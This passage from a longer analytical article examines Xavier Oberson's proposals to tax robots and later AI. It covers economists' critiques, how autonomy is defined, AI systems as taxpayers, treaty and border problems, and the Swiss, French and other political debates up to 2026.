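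Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2019) found that a state should tax robots while they replace only some routine workers, because the tax supports the wages of those who remain. Once robots have replaced all of them, there are no such wages to support, and the tax only makes production less efficient. The model then drops the tax and relies on a universal income. This is awkward for Oberson, because his main worry is mass replacement. However, the model is about inequality, whereas he wants to replace lost revenue, and a universal income would itself cost a great deal.

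Estimates of the best rate for a robot tax vary widely. Guerreiro and colleagues calculated rates above 30% of the value of robots in some simulations. Uwe Thuemmel, an economist at the University of Zurich who also wrote for the Barcelona report, calculated about 1%, as did Costinot and Werning (2018). Thuemmel put the gain from adding such a tax to a well-designed income tax at about 20 dollars per person a year and concluded that the case for it was weak. He would reconsider if politics prevented income tax from becoming more progressive. By comparison, the imputed salary tax in the worked example adds a third to the yearly cost of the AI system. These models offer little support for a tax that heavy, unless the aim is to raise revenue.

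### A tax on capital

Rita de la Feria and Amparo Grau Ruiz, tax law professors in Leeds and Madrid, accepted more of Oberson's premise. In their own *Taxing Robots* (de la Feria and Grau Ruiz, 2022), they noted that taxes on labour made up about half of all tax revenue in OECD countries in 2018. They expected automation to reduce income tax revenue and thought higher corporate tax receipts were unlikely to make up the difference. But they rejected a robot tax as the remedy, arguing that until robots have legal capacity, it can only be a tax on using them, which is in effect an additional corporate tax on capital.

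Oberson would agree with the first half of that, and De la Feria and Grau Ruiz cite him for it. But why should a state that needs more revenue from capital single out robots? They suggest that people look at one tax at a time, so a gap in wage taxes seems to call for a new tax on something like a wage, even though the state could fill the gap from anywhere in the tax system. They also think people like the idea of taxing robots because robots are not us. This second point may explain the idea's appeal but does not refute it. The first is harder to answer. Oberson's 2026 slides list higher taxes on profits and capital income as alternatives, and his concern for the integrity of the tax system is a partial reply, but neither explains why a robot tax would be better.

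Chand and colleagues also called defining a robot a nearly insurmountable task. Oberson's form-neutral definition, based on autonomy and the effect on human work, works well for software, but the tax office must still decide how much autonomy is enough and whether a machine really replaced somebody. Chand and colleagues gave the example of a calculator, which speeds up office work and may lead a firm to hire fewer people without dismissing anyone. They warned that a narrow definition would soon be out of date and that a broad one could include household vacuum cleaners.

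Chand and colleagues expected firms to move their activities abroad if one country acted alone, and Oberson had said much the same in 2017. De la Feria and Grau Ruiz expected the tax to make companies in that country less competitive. Some governments were encouraging businesses to automate. Italy's 2020 budget offered tax credits of 6% to 40% for advanced equipment, and Poland planned to let businesses deduct an extra 50% of their spending on robots. Bogenschneider replied that capital tends to go to countries with high taxes, partly because deductions for investment are worth more there. But rich countries have both high taxes and plenty of capital for many reasons, so the pattern is weak evidence of how firms would respond to a new tax on robots. Oberson's answer is international coordination. Chand and colleagues complained that his book raised the difficult questions about tax treaties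 without answering them sufficiently.

### Neutrality between labour and capital

In *Robot Taxation* (2024), Dimitropoulou examined whether a robot tax could make the tax system neutral, so that taxes would not influence a firm's choice between people and machines. The book is based on her doctoral thesis at WU Vienna, which scheduled her defence for June 2022. Siemens, which makes automation equipment, funded the research. Dimitropoulou classified robots as capital and judged the imputed salary an inappropriate tax base, partly because it is larger than the benefit an employer gets from replacing workers.

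In the worked example the imputed salary is 800,000, but the firm is only 200,000 better off. Oberson has described the tax base both ways. In the OECD yearbook he equated imputed income with the economic advantage of using robots instead of people, which would be 200,000. In the Barcelona report he meant the salaries saved, which would be 800,000. The comparison with the rental value tax supports the smaller figure, since homeowners can deduct some of their costs and a firm could claim by analogy to deduct the cost of its AI. But the comparison is flawed for either figure, because a homeowner's saved rent would otherwise go untaxed, whereas a firm's saved wages already appear in its taxable profit. A tax on the smaller base would be easier to defend, but the state would recover little more than a third of its original revenue, as the last row of the table shows.

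Dimitropoulou also rejected special taxes on business assets and on turnover. She concluded that automation should prompt a broader reform of business taxation or of the overall balance between taxes. Oberson had commented on her earlier work in a joint chapter, *Taxation and the Society of the Future* (Dimitropoulou and Oberson, 2021), where he again compared robots with companies. He is not known to have replied to her later objection about the size of the tax base.

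## From taxing robots to taxing AI, 2024 to 2026

In March 2024 Edward Elgar published a second edition of Oberson's book, retitled *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. It has 250 pages, a third more than the first edition, and the publisher highlights a new analysis of VAT on businesses that use AI and on autonomous AI systems. The chapter "Robots as new legal persons" became "Artificial intelligence as a new legal or taxable person".

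Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, came into general use between the two editions. These programs learn from very large amounts of text and can summarise documents and write text and computer code. They do office work without a body, so "robot" had become a misleading name for what Oberson wanted to tax. In slides he presented at Sherbrooke, Quebec, in 2026, he wrote that the line between AI and robots had blurred in practice and that tax law should focus on AI's effects, not its form.

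### A definition based on autonomy and effect

The definition changed less than the new title suggests, because Oberson had already asked in 2017 for one that did not depend on physical form. The meaning of autonomy did change. Early in 2017 the journal of the Université de Genève described the robots in question as able to make decisions and correct themselves from experience. In his later commentary for CDBF, Oberson called AI autonomous if it can process information, make plans and carry them out by itself. For tax purposes, he saw no difference between a program on a network and one inside an industrial robot. The later test does not mention learning, which helps with language models. Most of them stop learning once their developer has trained them, so a business could have argued that its AI did not meet the older wording. Oberson leaves the exact definition to legislators.

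A spreadsheet in an insurance office falls outside the tax because it only calculates what someone tells it to and plans nothing. This is true even if it once allowed the insurer to manage with fewer bookkeepers. An agent is a program that carries out a task of many steps by itself. Suppose one reads claims, asks customers for missing documents and orders the payments, and the insurer no longer employs the clerk who did this. The tax would clearly apply, because the agent is autonomous and has replaced a person.

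A chatbot that drafts letters for a clerk to check and send is harder to classify. Suppose ten clerks each work 25% faster with it. Eight can now do the work of ten, and the insurer leaves two posts empty. The chatbot does nothing on its own, yet the state loses the taxes on two salaries, as it would if an agent had replaced two people. A law that requires autonomy would leave the chatbot untaxed, while one based only on the effect on jobs would also tax the spreadsheet.

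The autonomy requirement also gives companies a way to avoid the tax. The same program can be an assistant or an agent, depending on whether the insurer lets it send the letters itself. An insurer could keep one clerk to click "approve" on everything the agent proposes and tell the tax office that a human makes the decisions. A list of taxable products would therefore be of little use, and inspectors would have to examine how each business works.

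### From the user to the AI system

Oberson kept the two stages he had outlined for robots in 2017. Businesses would first pay tax for using AI in place of people, through an imputed salary or another model from the first edition. The AI system itself would become the taxpayer once tax law recognised that it had its own ability to pay. Oberson thinks taxing use may not be enough in the long term, but he sets no date for the second stage.

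Oberson's economic argument for the tax on use is neutrality: if the state taxes a person's pay, it should also tax the same work when AI does it. The tax on AI as such depends instead on the legal principle of ability to pay. In 2017 Oberson called this ability "electronic". In the 2026 slides the term is "objective", and the suggested basis is the ability to control funds.

His commentary lists four conditions that an AI system would have to meet:

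- **Autonomy.** The system must pass the test described above.
- **Separate assets.** It needs property that the law keeps apart from its owner's, or the tax office would have nothing to collect from.
- **Identification.** The tax office must be able to tell one system from another. A machine can carry a serial number, but a business can run a thousand copies of a program in the morning and delete them in the evening. If the law exempted small taxpayers, the owner would want to count a thousand small ones instead of one large one.
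- **Human control.** A person must remain in charge of the system.

The second condition limits what tax law can do alone. Private law decides who owns things, so parliament would have to change that as well before an AI system could have assets of its own. Oberson now writes of tax legislation recognising "taxable AI units", which sounds like a smaller step than full legal personality, but these units would also need the change in private law before they could own anything.

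Autonomy and human control are also in tension, though a system can have both if it runs its daily business alone while a human keeps the power to stop it, much as shareholders can dismiss a director. But if that human can also take the system's money, it is hard to see why the money shows the system's ability to pay rather than the human's.

### Taxing the money that passes through

The state could tax an AI taxpayer on its income, as it taxes a company. Oberson also suggests taxing the money that passes through the system, with software that deducts the tax from each transaction and sends it to the authorities. Nobody would need to calculate a profit, and the state would receive the tax immediately.

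The weakness is that the tax depends on how much money an AI system handles, not on how much it earns. Suppose a system buys supplies for its customers, spends CHF 1 million of their money in a year and earns a 1% commission, or CHF 10,000. A 0.5% tax on the money spent would be CHF 5,000, half of what the system earned. If the commission were 0.1%, the tax would be five times the system's earnings. And if the same payment passed through three AI systems, the state would collect the tax three times.

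VAT avoids this accumulation by letting businesses deduct the tax they have already paid to suppliers. Oberson suggests making AI systems liable for VAT, but in the slides he put a question mark after the right to deduct. With that right, the change would often raise no extra revenue. The AI system would charge VAT to the business using it, the business would deduct it, and the state would collect the same amount from the final consumer as before. The main exceptions would be customers that generally cannot deduct VAT, such as banks, insurers and hospitals. Without the right to deduct, the tax would build up at every step.

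If humans own an AI system, a tax on it lowers their return unless they pass the cost on to workers and customers, as Schnyder expected owners to do with part of a robot tax. Carbon (2026), in *Les États dans les starting-blocks pour taxer l’IA*, an opinion piece in a French free-market journal, argued that workers would necessarily bear the cost of AI taxes. That claim is too strong, because who bears the cost depends on the system and the market. Where owners can move a system abroad, they will escape much of the tax, and the people who cannot move will pay more of it.

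States tax companies despite the same uncertainty, partly because it is easier to collect from one company than from thousands of shareholders, some of them abroad. Oberson could defend a tax on AI systems in the same way. However, most commercial AI systems are already owned or run by a company, which the state can tax. Treating an AI system as a separate taxpayer would be most useful if the system held money that no person or company could claim, but such a system would also be the hardest to keep under human control.

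### Borders

In his slides, Oberson applied his 2017 warning about the relocation of robots to AI infrastructure as well. The risk seems much greater for a tax on AI itself, because software can move to a foreign server in minutes. A tax on the use of AI would depend on where the user is. A Geneva insurer that replaced its clerks with AI would owe the tax wherever the servers were, and could avoid it only by moving its claims department.

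His list also includes transfer pricing, the prices that companies in the same group charge each other. A group could let a foreign subsidiary own the AI and charge the Swiss one a high fee for it, shifting profit out of Switzerland. This would not affect a tax on an imputed salary, which depends on the wages the Swiss business no longer pays. That is an advantage over a higher profit tax and a partial answer to critics who ask why a state should single out AI.

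Oberson wrote that how double taxation treaties apply would depend on the essential features of the tax. These treaties generally cover taxes on income and capital. If the law treats the imputed salary as profit, a foreign business would probably owe the tax only if it had a permanent establishment in the country, meaning a fixed place of business such as an office. An American company that answered Swiss customers' calls with AI from American servers would then not owe the tax, but its Swiss competitor would. If the law treats the tax as a social contribution, the treaties probably do not apply, and two states could tax the same AI without having to relieve the double taxation. If the AI system itself were the taxpayer, the states would also have to agree whether it counts as a person under the treaty and where it is resident.

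World Trade Organization rules restrict a state's ability to protect its own businesses with taxes that treat foreign goods or services worse than domestic ones, and EU law restricts its members further. Oberson listed both sets of rules as problems to solve and called for a framework from the UN, the OECD or the EU.

The closest precedent for a common tax on AI is the 15% minimum tax on large multinational groups, which the OECD and the G20 negotiated. According to a committee record of the French Assemblée nationale, the participating states formally agreed at the beginning of 2026 to adapt it for American groups, because American law already has rules against the under-taxation of foreign subsidiaries. This shows that states can agree on a common tax, although the United States, where many leading AI companies are based, obtained its own terms.

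Switzerland has the same problem on a smaller scale. The Conseil fédéral's *Préserver l’attrait, assurer les finances* (2026), the government's report on long-term tax strategy, explains that the Confederation may levy only the taxes the constitution names, while the cantons may create others unless the constitution forbids it. Geneva might therefore be able to tax AI before the Confederation could, but a business could avoid the tax by moving to another canton.

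### Alternatives

Oberson's slides list other remedies besides an AI tax, including higher taxes on profits and capital income, a tax on data, and digital services taxes, which usually fall on the turnover of large internet companies.

According to the government's report, personal income tax brought in CHF 64 billion in 2023 and social contributions on wages 53 billion, together 53% of Swiss tax revenue. Taxes on wealth, company profit and capital, and investment income brought in about 46 billion. If AI reduced revenue from personal income tax and social contributions by a tenth, the state would lose almost 12 billion, and the other taxes would have to raise about a quarter more to replace it. If only wages fell by a tenth, the loss would be smaller, because personal income tax also covers pensions and investment income.

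Switzerland has some room to raise taxes on companies. They pay about 20% on their profit in the city of Zurich and less than 15% in many cantons, against an OECD average of about 24%. But the cantons compete for businesses, and the government wants to keep the country attractive to them. Switzerland also exempts private capital gains. If AI made shareholders richer mainly by raising share prices, they would owe no income tax on the gain, though the yearly wealth tax would capture part of it. Switzerland could tax those gains without having to define AI.

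### Publications and interviews

Oberson has continued to make the case to specialists and the public. In a European tax law journal, he asked whether the law was moving towards an AI tax, according to Oberson Abels' *Towards taxation of AI?* (2025). His subsequent research handbook chapter, *Taxation of artificial intelligence* (2025), sets out economic and constitutional grounds for taxing AI itself or its use, but again leaves open who is right about its impact. BSN Press published the French edition of the book the same year.

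On 30 June 2025 the *Tribune de Genève* ran an article with Oberson's analysis under a headline saying that taxing AI would be necessary to limit the social damage, according to Oberson Abels' *Prof. Xavier Oberson shares his views on the challenges posed by AI* (2025). The newspaper was less cautious than Oberson, who had said the tax would be needed only if the pessimistic forecast came true.

Swiss television also asked him about cantons that use AI to process tax returns. Oberson Abels' *Prof. Xavier Oberson for RTS* (2025) reports that he wanted the authorities to explain the steps the AI takes to justify the amount of tax. Taxpayers can hardly contest a figure if they cannot see how the office reached it. He does not object to the technology itself, and the Sherbrooke slides recommend using AI to prevent fraud and collect tax.

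In January 2026 Oberson Abels announced another tax chapter by Xavier Oberson, in the second edition of the book *Artificial Intelligence*. The Sherbrooke slides, published in May 2026, are his latest known text on the subject.

### The political debate and the evidence on jobs

The National Council refused to commission a study of robot taxes in 2018 but changed its position in the spring of 2026. In January, its economic affairs committee split 12 to 12 on a request for a study of how AI will affect the labour market and tax revenue, and the chair broke the tie in favour. The full chamber then approved the request by 100 votes to 88, against the government's wishes, according to *Sessionsrückblick Frühjahrssession 2026* (2026), a review by Swico, the Swiss digital industry's association.

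The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said a report already in preparation would cover AI. Opponents added that Switzerland's tax system can adapt because it taxes both income and capital. One of them, member of parliament Dobler, suspected a pretext for a "robot tax" on AI. Swico opposed any tax on a technology and cited the federal tax administration's criticism from 2018. The vote requires the government only to study the question.

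Keller-Sutter's tax strategy report of June 2026 lists AI as one of three structural challenges, alongside international tax rules and an ageing population. It also describes AI as an opportunity for productivity and prosperity, and identifies a need for action mainly in company taxation.

Politicians abroad were divided. Carbon reports that the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wanted to tax the very high turnover from AI to finance the transition, and that the American senator Ron Wyden proposed a tax on the turnover of data centre operators. Both proposals would tax the suppliers of AI, whereas Oberson would start with the businesses that use it in place of workers. A French bill is closer to his plan. Its text on the Assemblée nationale website proposes a contribution on automated systems and AI to help finance social security. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, told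 the Senate he was absolutely convinced that France should not tax robots. 24matins' *Bill Gates pousse une taxe sur les robots* (2026) reports that Gates renewed his own proposal in August 2026, arguing that employers pay charges when they hire a person but not when they buy a machine.

Many economists now share Oberson's fear, though not necessarily his remedy. In July 2026 more than 1,000 economists and AI researchers, 17 of them Nobel laureates, signed a letter that, according to Carbon's summary, predicts massive job losses and a shift of income from workers to the owners of capital. This forecast is stronger than the one Oberson relied on in 2017, but it supports taxing capital in general at least as much as taxing AI.

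The employment data do not yet settle the matter. In a question published by the Assemblée nationale, a French member of parliament cites a study associated with the economist Philippe Aghion, which found that adopting AI increases employment, but rightly objects that its data, from 2014 to 2020, predate the current language models. Swiss public revenue was growing strongly in June 2026, so the loss that Oberson fears had not appeared in the totals. These figures weaken the case for introducing a tax urgently more than the case for preparing one.

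The same question cites a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages fall towards zero if automation is fast enough. This would also be a problem for Oberson's first tax, because imputed salaries would fall along with real ones, and revenue would shrink when the state most needed it. The law could avoid this by fixing the tax base at the wages that businesses paid before they introduced AI.
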